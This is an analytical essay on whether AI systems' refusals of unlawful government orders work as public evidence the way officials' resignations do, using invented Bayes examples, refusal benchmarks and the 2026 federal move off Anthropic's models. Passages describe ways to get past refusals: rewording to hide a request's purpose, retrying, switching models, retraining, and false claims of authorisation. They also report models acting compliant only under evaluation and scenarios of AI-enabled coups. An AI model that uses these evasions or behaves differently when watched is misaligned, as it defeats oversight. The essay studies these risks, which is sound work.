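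Weisband and Franck found that only 3% of American officials who resigned in protest regained an equal or higher government post. This suggests that resigning used to be a large sacrifice, though they didn't count other rewards, such as book deals. The sacrifice also depends on the official's friends. A Democrat who resigns from a Republican administration may lose a salary but gain admirers, while a Republican may lose friends as well. The public seems to take this into account. Robinson cites earlier research by Matthew Baum and Tim Groeling showing that criticism of a president from his own party is far more influential than criticism people expect.

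Rewards do not always bring more people forward. Florida Atlantic University describes an experiment on paying people to report fraud. When the risks of reporting seemed to outweigh the reward, people who knew about the payments were much less likely to report than people who had not been told of them. The offer of money may have led people to weigh risk against reward rather than consider their duty. The prospect of a book deal might therefore put off some honest officials as well as attract dishonest ones.

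### Can an AI refusal count without a sacrifice?

An AI system has no salary or career to give up. One could argue from this that its refusals tell the public nothing:

1. A protest is evidence that an order was unlawful only if protests are more common over unlawful orders than over lawful ones.
2. Resignations pass this test because they are costly, so officials rarely resign over orders they think lawful.
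3. An AI system loses nothing by refusing.
4. Nothing else makes AI refusals less common when orders are lawful.
5. Therefore an AI refusal is not evidence that the order was unlawful.

The conclusion follows, but premise 4 is doubtful. A breathalyser loses nothing when it gives a false reading, yet police rely on it because technicians have checked it against samples of known strength. Testers could similarly give an AI system thousands of orders that lawyers had already classified as lawful or unlawful, and count how many of each it refused. A low and known rate of mistaken refusals would then give the public reason to trust the system's refusals, as personal sacrifice gives them reason to trust the official's protest.

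Premise 3 is true of the system itself, although its developer may lose a contract if government customers dislike the refusals. That loss would be a costly signal from the developer about its general policy, but it would be little evidence about any particular order, because the developer usually decides how the model behaves before anyone gives the order.

Showing that the error rate is low takes a lot of testing. If a system refuses none of 300 lawful test orders, the testers can be about 95% confident that its true rate of mistaken refusals is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 lawful orders without a refusal. The test orders would also have to resemble the disputed ones that officials give, which are probably harder to classify than examples written for a test. The results would apply only to the version tested, so the testers would have to start again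 whenever the developer changed the model.

A system that refuses more bad orders may also refuse more orders it should have followed. *When Robots Say No* (2025) used a simulation to compare several rules for refusing commands. A robot that always complied had an unsafe-compliance rate of 70.2%. A simple rule of refusing risky commands cut this to 25.8%, and 91% of its refusals were justified. A robot that learned by trial and error cut it to 0.5%, but it refused almost twice as often as the simple rule, and only 78% of its refusals were justified. The risks of simulated robot commands are easier to score than the legality of a government order.

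### What one refusal or resignation shows

Nobody has measured how often officials or AI systems object to unlawful government orders, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose there are 10,000 orders that somebody might plausibly object to, and 1% are unlawful. An official resigns publicly over 20% of the unlawful orders and 0.1% of the lawful ones. An AI system refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 2% of the lawful ones.

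| | Unlawful orders | Lawful orders | Chance that the order was unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official resigns | 20 | 9.9 | 67% |
| Official does not resign | 80 | 9,890.1 | 0.8% |
| AI system refuses | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| AI system does not refuse | 10 | 9,702 | 0.1% |

The last column is the share of orders in each row that are unlawful. For a resignation, that is 20 out of 29.9.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result. Before anyone objects, the odds that an order is unlawful are 1 to 99. An official is 200 times as likely to resign over an unlawful order as over a lawful one (20% divided by 0.1%), so a resignation raises the odds to 200 to 99. The AI system is only 45 times as likely to refuse an unlawful order as a lawful one, so a refusal raises the same starting odds to 45 to 99.

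In this example, a resignation is much stronger evidence of an unlawful order than an AI refusal is, even though the AI system catches more than four times as many unlawful orders. An order is still about 31 times as likely to be unlawful once an AI has refused it, which would justify a closer look. However, reviewers would face nearly ten times as many refusals as resignations.

People can infer more when an AI system does not refuse an order than when an official does not resign over one. Officials stay in their jobs after most unlawful orders, so if no one resigns, the chance that an order is unlawful falls only from 1% to 0.8%. If the AI system does not refuse, the chance falls to 0.1%. A legislature that could see every refusal would have good reason to worry less about the orders the system did not refuse.

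That reassurance depends on refusals being visible. If the public hears of only one AI refusal in ten, hearing of none leaves the chance at about 0.9%. The problem would be worse if officials chose which refusals to mention. Suppose they complain about half of the mistaken refusals, because these obstruct their work, but reveal only 5% of the correct ones. The public would then hear of 99 mistaken refusals and between four and five correct ones, so only about 4% of the refusals it heard of would involve an unlawful order.

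The most important assumption about the AI system is its rate of mistaken refusals. If that rate fell from 2% to 0.45%, an AI refusal would be as strong a sign of an unlawful order as the official's resignation. If the system refused every unlawful order instead of 90% of them, the probability that a refused order is unlawful would rise only from 31% to 34%.

The official's advantage depends just as heavily on the assumption that officials resign over only 0.1% of lawful orders. If they resigned over 1%, perhaps because leaving had become profitable or fashionable, a resignation would imply only a 17% chance that the order was unlawful, making it weaker evidence than the AI refusal.

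The results also depend on the starting figure of 1%. If 10% of contested orders were unlawful, a resignation would raise the chance that the order was unlawful to 96% and an AI refusal would raise it to 83%, so both would be strong evidence. The AI system's mistakes therefore matter less under an executive who often gives unlawful orders.

Several resignations over the same order can be much stronger evidence than one. If two officials decided to resign independently of each other, the chance that the order was unlawful would rise above 99%. Colleagues talk to each other and often leave together, so the true figure would be lower. Two copies of the same AI model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so they are much less independent than two colleagues, and asking a second copy adds little evidence.

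### How people judge objections by machines

These calculations assume that people weigh an AI refusal by its error rate. Experiments suggest they also care what kind of judgment the machine is making and whose interests it serves.

People sometimes blame a machine more than a person for declining to act. In a common test, a robot or a person can save several lives by sacrificing one, but does nothing. American participants in earlier studies blamed the robot more, and *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) found a parallel pattern in Japan. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports that people apply the same norms to both when asked beforehand what each should do. If the difference in blame carries over to government, an AI system that refused an order during an emergency might get less sympathy than an official who refused for the same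 reason. But refusing to sacrifice someone to save others is a harder case than refusing to open a politically motivated audit.

People are also less likely to suspect a machine than a person of having hidden motives. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on companies that appoint either an AI system or a person to enforce ethical rules. In one, 299 people who read about a bank rated the AI system's ulterior motives at 3.02 on a seven-point scale and the human's at 4.36. They also rated the bank's arrangement more favourably with the AI system, at 5.24 against 4.21.

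Personal sacrifice can help show that an official who objects is sincere, which matters because the public suspects that such officials may be lying or seeking attention. If people do not suspect an AI system of lying or seeking attention, it has less need to prove its sincerity. People may still suspect the developer, especially if its executives are known to oppose the president.

The advantage was smaller when people compared the two directly. Nyilasy and colleagues asked 302 Americans whether an AI system or a person would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 (the person) to 100 (the AI). The average was 47, close to even, for applying rules the company had already adopted, and 34, a clear preference for the person, for deciding what the rules should be.

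An AI refusal may therefore be more persuasive when it rests on a specific law, as the tax agent's would in the earlier example. An AI system that refused a lawful but cruel deportation order would be making a moral decision of its own, which people seem less willing to leave to a machine.

People also hold a bad record against an AI system. In another of the experiments, some of the 601 participants learned that the AI system or the person had previously put profit ahead of ethics. Willingness to buy the company's shoes fell by almost the same amount in both cases, from 4.85 to 3.49 for the AI system and from 4.53 to 3.19 for the person. Buying shoes is very different from judging a president, but the result suggests that a few well-known mistaken refusals could damage an AI system's credibility.

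Giving reasons may help. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) presented participants with moral judgments that differed from their own, some from an AI model that explained itself and some from one that did not. One person who saw only the verdict said that AI was not yet developed enough to trust on such questions. Another, who had thought an act "categorically wrong", said the model's explanation had made the case seem ambiguous. These individual comments do not show how many people changed their minds. But a refusal that cites the law it relies on at least gives outsiders something to check, whether or not they trust the machine.

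## Would anyone outside learn that an AI system had refused?

People can weigh an AI refusal as evidence only if they hear about it. When the aide in the tax example closes the chat window, nobody else knows that the White House wanted donors audited. One can argue that most AI refusals in government would stay unknown in the same way:

1. AI systems sometimes refuse improper instructions from officials.
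2. The requester is often the only person who sees the refusal.
3. The AI system has no channel to outsiders, and developers build it to keep government secrets.
4. The requester has no reason to tell anyone.
5. The executive controls any record of the refusal.
6. Therefore people outside the executive will rarely learn that an AI system has refused.

Premise 1 only means that there is something to find out. Premises 2 to 5 rule out learning it from a bystander, the AI system, the requester and a stored file, respectively. Any one of these sources could reveal a refusal, so all four premises have to hold in most cases for the conclusion to follow. The list leaves out the developer, whose computers may process the request, though a zero data retention contract can rule out that source too.

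### How often models refuse

The published evidence comes from tests in which researchers write the requests themselves. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 768 English requests to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. The requests were divided equally into four groups. In one, the user wanted to gain power at nobody's expense. In a second, the user wanted to make somebody else lose power, and in a third, to take power from somebody else, which the researchers call power grabbing. Requests in the fourth group shifted no power but involved other things that models tend to refuse.

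The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's, 14.5% of requests to weaken someone else and 23.6% of power grabs. They refused 13.8% of power grabs when one person stood to lose power and 41.3% when a whole society did. The odds of refusing a power request were about 2.7 times as high in government settings as in the average setting. Requests that shifted no power showed a similar but statistically uncertain pattern, so models may be more cautious about government in general.

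The models usually helped even when the target was a whole society. Average refusal rates across all the requests ranged from 1.3% for one model to 35.2% for another, so an agency's choice of model could determine whether there are any refusals for outsiders to learn about.

None of these requests specified a method, so a model that helped was not necessarily helping anyone break the law. The automated judge that scored the replies counted a reply as a refusal only if it gave no significant help. The refusal rates therefore leave out partial refusals, such as when a model did half the task and declined the rest.

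Models resist more when the request is openly repressive. *The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) tested five models on 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods, at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. GPT-5.4, for instance, declined to build a system that would disrupt protests and identify their organisers by facial recognition. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most direct requests, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

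Almost all of this resistance disappeared when Hall asked for routine changes to software that plainly served an authoritarian purpose. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database. Opus 4.6 added logging to a program that gave worse answers to a company's critics. The aide might likewise get the tax agent to comply by asking it to match two lists and open a case for every name on both, in which case there would be no refusal for anyone to learn about.

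Hall also gives the case for letting models comply. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could be ordinary administration or part of a system of repression, and the model often cannot determine which. On this view, an elected government should decide what officials may ask for, and private companies should not overrule it through their models. Hall thinks each side is partly right, but wants models to at least be able to recognise what they are helping to build.

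Newer models seem better at this. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* copies the test's public leaderboard for July 2026, which covers 20 models and 103 scenarios withheld from developers. Claude Fable 5 resisted 91.3% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 11.7%. Some of the copied figures are inconsistent. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has 0% overall but a perfect score on direct requests, so the broad ranking is more trustworthy than any single number. According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic uses the test in training, so some of its models' improvement may come from practice on similar questions.

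A newer model can also refuse less. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model cooperates with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, and more readily accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. An aide might be more likely to get such a model's help by typing that the White House counsel had approved the audits.

Test results may also overstate how often a model would refuse in an agency. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to build AI agents that refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit the user. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which a model obeys the law during evaluation and stops once oversight weakens, and cites experiments in which models recognised they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour.

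Many refusals have nothing to do with restraining the powerful. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 such requests, even though most replies engaged with the reasons against the rule. In a government office, an AI system could refuse to help a clerk get around an improper directive from a superior.

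AI systems sometimes refuse improper instructions, but mainly when the official is blunt and the agency has bought one of the more resistant models.

### Who sees the refusal

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals with censorship on social media. Outsiders can find and count deleted posts, whereas "a refusal is seen only by the user who encountered it".

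Outsiders can learn some of what a model refuses, without access to anyone's conversations, by asking it the same questions themselves. Liu and colleagues did this by sending ten models political requests that were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the planned activity was peaceful and supported the government.

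But such tests reveal only what a model tends to refuse. Suppose a newspaper tested the tax agency's agent and found that it would not audit political donors. Readers would learn that the agent refuses such audits, but not that an aide had asked for one and been refused. The test would also have to use the agency's own version of the model. Hall acknowledges that tests on a public version cannot show what someone with special access inside the government or a developer could get a model to do.

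The number of people who see a refusal depends on how the agency arranges the work. In a private chat, only the aide reads the agent's reply. If the agent posts its replies on a shared case file, every auditor with access can read them. If the aide gives the order to an audit manager, who passes it to the agent, the manager also knows what the aide wanted and has less reason than the aide to hide it.

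Automation removes officials who could resign in protest. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. In one of its scenarios, a popular president announces AI systems for the whole executive branch that will put presidential directives first, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign, which informs the public, and the press objects, but the president goes ahead. Once the systems are in place, fewer officials remain who could see an improper order and resign over it.

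Forethought concedes that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal by default. It expects pressure for them to follow the law, especially in government and the military, where scrutiny will be greatest. A president who wanted a loyal AI workforce would have to overcome that pressure, but Forethought argues that a determined enough leader might well succeed. Its scenarios assume AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025.

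In some offices, one AI agent passes tasks to another, so a person may never see the refusal. When Martorell and colleagues rewrote their requests so that the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that a model would refuse to help with a power grab roughly doubled. If an official told an agent to arrange the audits and a second agent refused to open them, the official might see only a message that the task had failed.

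### Secrets and channels

Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* predicts that the executive branch's AI systems will not blow the whistle by default, because engineers will necessarily build them to protect government secrets. Conscientious employees and officers exposed the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and many other scandals. The paper warns that officials may therefore give their most controversial work to AI systems.

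The whistleblowers in those scandals exposed things that people had already done. A refused instruction is harder to discover because it has no victims. If the tax agent refuses to audit the donors, they never receive an audit notice and have nothing to ask about.

A chatbot that can only answer its user cannot alert anyone else that it has refused. An agent that sends emails or opens cases as part of its job could notify an inspector general, if the agency allowed messages to that address and the developer had trained the model to send them.

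An AI system can also keep secrets from the public while reporting to a few people. Inspectors general already handle classified material, so a system can report to one without revealing anything to a newspaper. The scholars ask whether designers could make AI systems report automatically to Congress in appropriate cases. If so, a system that protects secrets could still blow the whistle, and the scholars' prediction holds only if nobody designs systems to do this.

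Some of the rules that developers publish for their models concern abuses of power. Martorell and colleagues cite Anthropic's position that its models should not help to concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's that its models should not erode civic participation. Such a rule may lead a model to decline the aide's request, but the donors would not learn anything from the refusal or from an explanation given to the aide. When GPT-5.4 refused to build the protest surveillance system, it explained that the system would "enable mass surveillance, repression, and targeted abuse". In an agency, only the official who had asked for the system might read that explanation.

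*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as it describes. Anthropic promises to be open about such gaps, for example in its system cards, and it kept that promise when it disclosed that Mythos 5.1 cooperates more readily with misuse. But a system card describes a model's general behavior, mostly in tests before release, so it would not mention what an aide asked for on a particular day.

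### When requesters talk

Requesters sometimes publicise a refusal, particularly when they think the AI system was wrong. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Live in the Future quotes the company's complaint that the safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face instead analysed the attack with a Chinese model on its own computers.

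Officials may also publicise a restriction if they expect voters to side with them. Hall recounts that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic's executives could answer reporters' questions about that refusal. When a model declines a single instruction, nobody can explain the refusal publicly on its behalf unless the developer knows about it and chooses to comment.

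An aide whose request to audit political donors is refused by an AI system has strong reason to keep quiet. But the aide may have to tell a superior why the audits have not begun, and a superior who had no part in the plan could then report it. A junior official who typed the request on orders might save a copy for protection. It is therefore too strong to say that the person refused has "no reason to tell", although this fits the worst case, in which the person who wants the unlawful act also types the instruction.

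People have more reason to complain when an AI system wrongly refuses their request than to reveal that it rightly refused one, so the public is likely to hear about a larger share of the mistaken refusals than of the correct ones.

### Records and digital government

A stored copy of the aide's request could reach an investigator later, even if the aide doesn't want it to. But the agency usually decides whether to store the request, how long to keep it and who may read it. A court can order the agency to hand over a file only if the agency has kept it.

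In *The Chancellor Trap*, a study of AI failures, Niu (2026) suggests that digital government may limit what the public hears, because it can absorb problems internally before they become public controversies. Niu compares this to imperial China, where officials who controlled the flow of documents could decide what the emperor knew.

To test this, Niu collected data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The main outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on press reports and other open sources, recorded any incident in a given country and year. Niu compared this with the country's score a year earlier on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which measures how extensive and advanced a government's digital services are. Niu compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a general trend across the years.

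| What the model predicts | Coefficient on digital services (standard error) | Countries | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the database records any incident, linear model | −1.004 (0.498) | 10 | 80 |
| Whether the database records any incident, logit model | −6.337 (3.190) | 6 | 48 |
| Incidents per million people | −0.018 (0.124) | 10 | 80 |

In the linear model, a rise of 0.1 in the index, which runs from 0 to 1, goes with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database records any incident. That result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The result from the logit model, which is better suited to yes-or-no outcomes, is significant, but that model uses only six countries because the other four either had an incident every year or never had one. Digital services showed no clear relationship with the number of incidents per person.

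Niu calls this a plausibility probe, a check on whether the idea fits the data at all. A government that prevents failures and one that hides them leave the same empty record, so the numbers cannot be used to tell them apart. Niu argues for concealment by citing Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Both countries scored very highly on digital government, yet harm built up in both for a long time before it drew much public attention. We know about these cases only because the scandals eventually broke, so they show that digital administration can coexist with hidden harm, but not how often it does.

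The study is about failures, and refusals may be even harder to see. People who received a false debt notice at least knew that something had happened to them.

### How visible human refusals are

The comparison so far has been with an official who resigns and publishes a letter. Few American officials have done that, and those who refuse but stay in their jobs usually keep quiet. If the aide had telephoned a human auditor who simply said no, the White House's interest in the donors might have stayed just as secret.

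People can also dispute what was said in a telephone call, as they did in South Korea over "commandos" and "lawmakers". A typed instruction to an AI system would have settled the wording if somebody had kept it. A leaked document also convinces people more easily than a recollection does. The Pentagon Papers and the files that Edward Snowden took, both on Lawfare's list of scandals, were persuasive partly because people could read them.

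As long as some human staff remain, one of them may leak the text. Suppose six administrators can read everything officials type to the tax agent, and each independently has a 3% chance of leaking an unlawful request. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%. That is close to the 20% chance of a public resignation over an unlawful order in the earlier invented example. If the aide's plan required ten such requests, the chance of at least one leak would rise to about 84%.

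The second figure is probably too high, because an administrator who keeps quiet about one request is likely to keep quiet about the next. Both figures also depend heavily on the number of readers. With one administrator instead of six, the chance of a leak falls to 3% for each request, and if no text is stored, the administrators have nothing to leak.

Officials who refuse an order can describe it later, and the executive cannot erase their memories. Several Korean officers testified about their orders months after receiving them. A model does not normally retain a conversation once it has ended, so an investigator who questions it later will learn nothing about the aide unless a record exists.

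### Choices that decide what outsiders learn

Most of the premises depend on choices people make when they build or install the system. The developer's training largely determines whether the model refuses. The agency decides whether officials use the model in private chats or on shared files, how many staff remain to notice a refusal, whom an agent may contact and what the log contains. The exception is the requester's wish to keep an unlawful order quiet, which no design will remove.

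AI refusals could therefore become more visible than most human ones. But the agency answers to the same executive whose orders the refusals would expose. An administration that expected to give improper orders could choose private chats, few administrators and short storage periods, and defend each choice as a way to protect taxpayers' privacy or save money. Unless a law or contract fixes these choices in advance, AI refusals are most likely to stay hidden under the governments whose orders the public most needs to know about.

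## Getting a refused instruction carried out by another route

After the tax agent declines to audit the donors, the aide can still try to get the audits opened by rewording the request, giving the task to a different model, or having the agency retrain the model to comply. If any of these works within the hour, the refusal has done almost nothing to block the audits, and people outside the agency still don't know about it.

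### Correcting a refusal and getting around it

Agencies need to be able to overcome mistaken AI refusals, so a law can't simply ban all three kinds of circumvention. If the agent wrongly refuses to do a routine audit of a charity, somebody should still get the audit done, and rewording the request or using another model may be the quickest way. Hugging Face did much the same when commercial models refused to analyse an attack on its systems.

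Correcting a refusal and getting around it can involve the same methods. In a correction, somebody with authority over the work, preferably not the requester, reads the instruction in its original words, decides that it was lawful and proper, and takes responsibility for reversing the refusal. An aide who gets around the refusal avoids that decision.

No agency could hold a formal review every time a chatbot misunderstands a clerk. A rough test for small cases is whether the second request gives the model more or less information than the first. Adding a missing case number clarifies the request, but an aide who leaves out the word "donors" is hiding its purpose.

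Agencies also change models for reasons unrelated to refusals, such as price or speed. The new model may then carry out instructions that the old one declined, even if no one meant to get around the refusal.

### Asking again

Suppose the agent declines the aide's request 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. If the aide tries 20 times, the chance that the agent declines every time is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that it complies at least once, which is all the aide needs, is therefore about 64%.

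Real attempts are not independent. A model's answers vary partly by chance, but its training and the substance of the request stay the same each time. Suppose a model always refuses 90% of improper requests and complies with the other 10% half the time. Its average refusal rate is still 95%, but 20 attempts would succeed for only about 10% of requests. By treating attempts as independent, the 64% figure overstates how well asking again works.

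An aide can learn from each refusal, especially if the model explains it. If the chance of success started at 5% and rose by one percentage point with every attempt, the aide would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The explanations that help outsiders check a refusal therefore also help the aide get around it.

Persistent people can get past refusals. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that GAO investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks despite the models' safeguards. Developers try hard to prevent that kind of help, so a model's refusal to open an audit is probably no harder to overcome.

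By the same arithmetic, an executive who can ask 20 officials, each 95% likely to refuse, has a 64% chance of finding a willing one. But every official who refuses knows about the order. If each has a 20% chance of resigning publicly, as in the earlier invented example, ten refusals would lead to at least one public resignation about 89% of the time. Nixon found a willing official on his third attempt, and by then the search was a scandal. If an AI refuses the aide ten times in a chat window, no one else learns of the order.

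### Moving the task to another model

AI models refuse requests at widely different rates, so an official turned down by one has a good chance of finding another that will help.

In *AI and Civil Service Purges*, published on Schneier on Security in February 2025, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue more broadly that civil servants slow sudden change because there are so many of them and many outlast presidents. A new president's orders often have little effect until civil servants change what they do. Replacing tens of thousands of them is a huge undertaking, while replacing an AI system or changing its rules would be "much simpler". Schneier and Sanders think a single change to an AI system's instructions could redirect a welfare programme to favour one group over another.

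They accept that this could also help a newly elected government carry out the policies people voted for, but they worry that an authoritarian leader would have the same power.

A year later, US agencies showed how quickly they could change suppliers. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which wanted to keep limits on the military's use of its Claude models. He allowed six months for the phase-out. His stated reason was that the company was trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon into obeying its terms of service (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026).

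The Pentagon said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Hegseth also argued Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, later said that, independent of the dispute, it had been a mistake to rely on one model when the leading model changes every month, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

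Civilian agencies mostly cited the president's order. By 2 March the State, Treasury and Health departments had told staff to stop using Claude, as Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reported. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the health department pointed staff to ChatGPT and Gemini.

The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment policy, removed Claude from its public list of AI uses that week. It had only been testing Claude. In the same update it added Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The additions look like replacements for Claude, though a spokeswoman said they "were already underway" and did not result from its removal, according to FedScoop's *OPM drops Claude, adds Grok and Codex to AI use disclosure*.

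None of these stated reasons refers to a specific instruction that Claude had declined. The changes are evidence of how fast agencies can replace a model, but not that any official was getting around a refusal.

### How long a change of supplier takes

How quickly an agency could switch tools depended on how deeply it had built the model into its work. At the Treasury, about 100 engineers had used Claude to write code, and a spokesman said they moved to other tools "easily", according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models.

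The Pentagon took much longer. Replacing the model on a classified network takes minutes, but the replacement has to pass security reviews, engineers have to reconnect the software built around the old model, and staff have to learn what mistakes the new one makes. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, as saying that even installing Microsoft Office there takes "months and months and months".

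In March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving military operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Michael said in September, after the six months had run out, that the move was about 90% complete. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

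Seven months is still short compared with the time it takes to replace the staff of a large department. An agency can also reverse a change of model more easily than a purge of staff. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for other agencies, removed Anthropic from its platforms on 27 February. A month later, a court paused the president's order, and GSA then announced that it was restoring the company's models.

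An agency that switches models may have to accept a worse one. *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that the State Department's chatbot went from training data that ran to June 2025 back to data from May 2024. Cost has been less of an obstacle, since Anthropic and several rivals had offered their services to agencies for $1 a year. OpenAI has since moved from a flat fee to charging for use, according to Robles's *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (2026). That may make heavy use more expensive, but an agency could keep a second supplier in reserve and pay little until it needed one.

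These changes support Schneier and Sanders's claim that a model is easy to replace. They do not test the situation the two writers fear most, in which AI systems have already replaced most of the staff. The Pentagon was using Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, according to Kahn, so the analysts and officers who used it were still there to object to an order.

### Who would notice

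People learned about the move away from Claude because Trump announced it on social media. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, publicly questioned whether politics was driving the decision. Agencies confirmed the changes, and reporters obtained internal memos.

A quiet change might leave few public traces. FedScoop found that about half of 20 agencies' 2025 AI inventories mentioned Claude or Anthropic, and considered this almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, so readers could not have learned from it that the department had stopped using the model. The inventories also leave out national security uses.

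Officials may not even need to change suppliers. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil website now offers Grok and ChatGPT alongside Gemini. Having several models protects the department if one supplier fails or falls behind. It may also let an official whose request one model declines try another without a new contract or anyone's approval.

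Staff cuts reduce the number of people who might notice a refused instruction being carried out by another route. An Agriculture Department official said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop to check what an AI system does (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

### Retraining the model

Further training can remove a model's refusals. An agency can do this by itself only if it has a copy of the model and staff who know how to train it. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer has to do the training or allow it, so some of the developer's employees would know about it.

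Governments also have ordinary reasons to adjust a model, such as teaching it military terms or reducing mistaken refusals. Vincent reports that Pentagon staff already use versions of commercial models tuned for government. Retraining is therefore weak evidence that an agency is circumventing a refusal, unless one also knows which requests the model used to decline.

An executive can pressure an official who refuses, but an official who gives in will remember having objected. A retrained model may keep the same name and interface, and auditors who use it every day might not notice the change. Retraining also affects every later request, while asking again gets only one instruction carried out.

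| | Time | Main cost | Who has to know | Does a post fall vacant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing an official who refuses | Hours if a deputy is willing, otherwise much longer | Lost experience and possible publicity | The official, the successor and usually colleagues | Yes |
| Asking again | Minutes | Almost nothing | Only the requester | No |
| Choosing another model the agency already has | Minutes | Almost nothing | Only the requester | No |
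| Changing supplier across an agency | Days for a simple chatbot, about seven months at the Pentagon | Security reviews, new software connections and staff training | Technical staff, users and both suppliers | No |
| Retraining in-house | Depends on the model and how much testing the agency does | Engineers and computing power | The engineers and whoever gives the order | No |

When an official leaves a post, reporters and legislators can ask why, even if the official says nothing. When an agency retrains a model that has refused an instruction, or switches to another supplier, it leaves no empty post for them to ask about. But either change takes engineers, and an engineer who learns the reason for it could refuse, resign or talk to a reporter.

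### Requiring Congress to approve the system

American law leaves agencies largely free to choose which AI models they use. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the broad measures against Anthropic were unlawful, but wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The next month, an appeals court upheld a separate Pentagon measure against the company.

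O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes limiting that freedom for the most dangerous uses. Congress would ban AI by default from certain government work, which O'Keefe calls Protected Use Cases, and approve particular systems through ordinary laws. O'Keefe's examples are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. Civil tax audits are not among these examples, so the law would cover the aide's agent only if Congress added them.

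The idea comes from the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. O'Keefe argues that if a few AI systems could do nearly all the work of a department, their design would matter at least as much as who heads it. At present the president needs the Senate's consent to appoint a new attorney general but not to give the Justice Department a new AI model.

An agency could build and test a system without approval. The president would then send Congress a report describing the models, the safeguards and the test results. Congress could specify who may use the system and for what, demand regular reports, set an expiry date, and make the approval void if the agency broke the conditions. Officials who wilfully used an unapproved system, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

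Each approval would also list permitted and prohibited modifications. O'Keefe suggests allowing changes that maintain the system's core functions, improve its user interface or strengthen its security against hackers. Congress could prohibit the agency from adapting the software for new and riskier uses.

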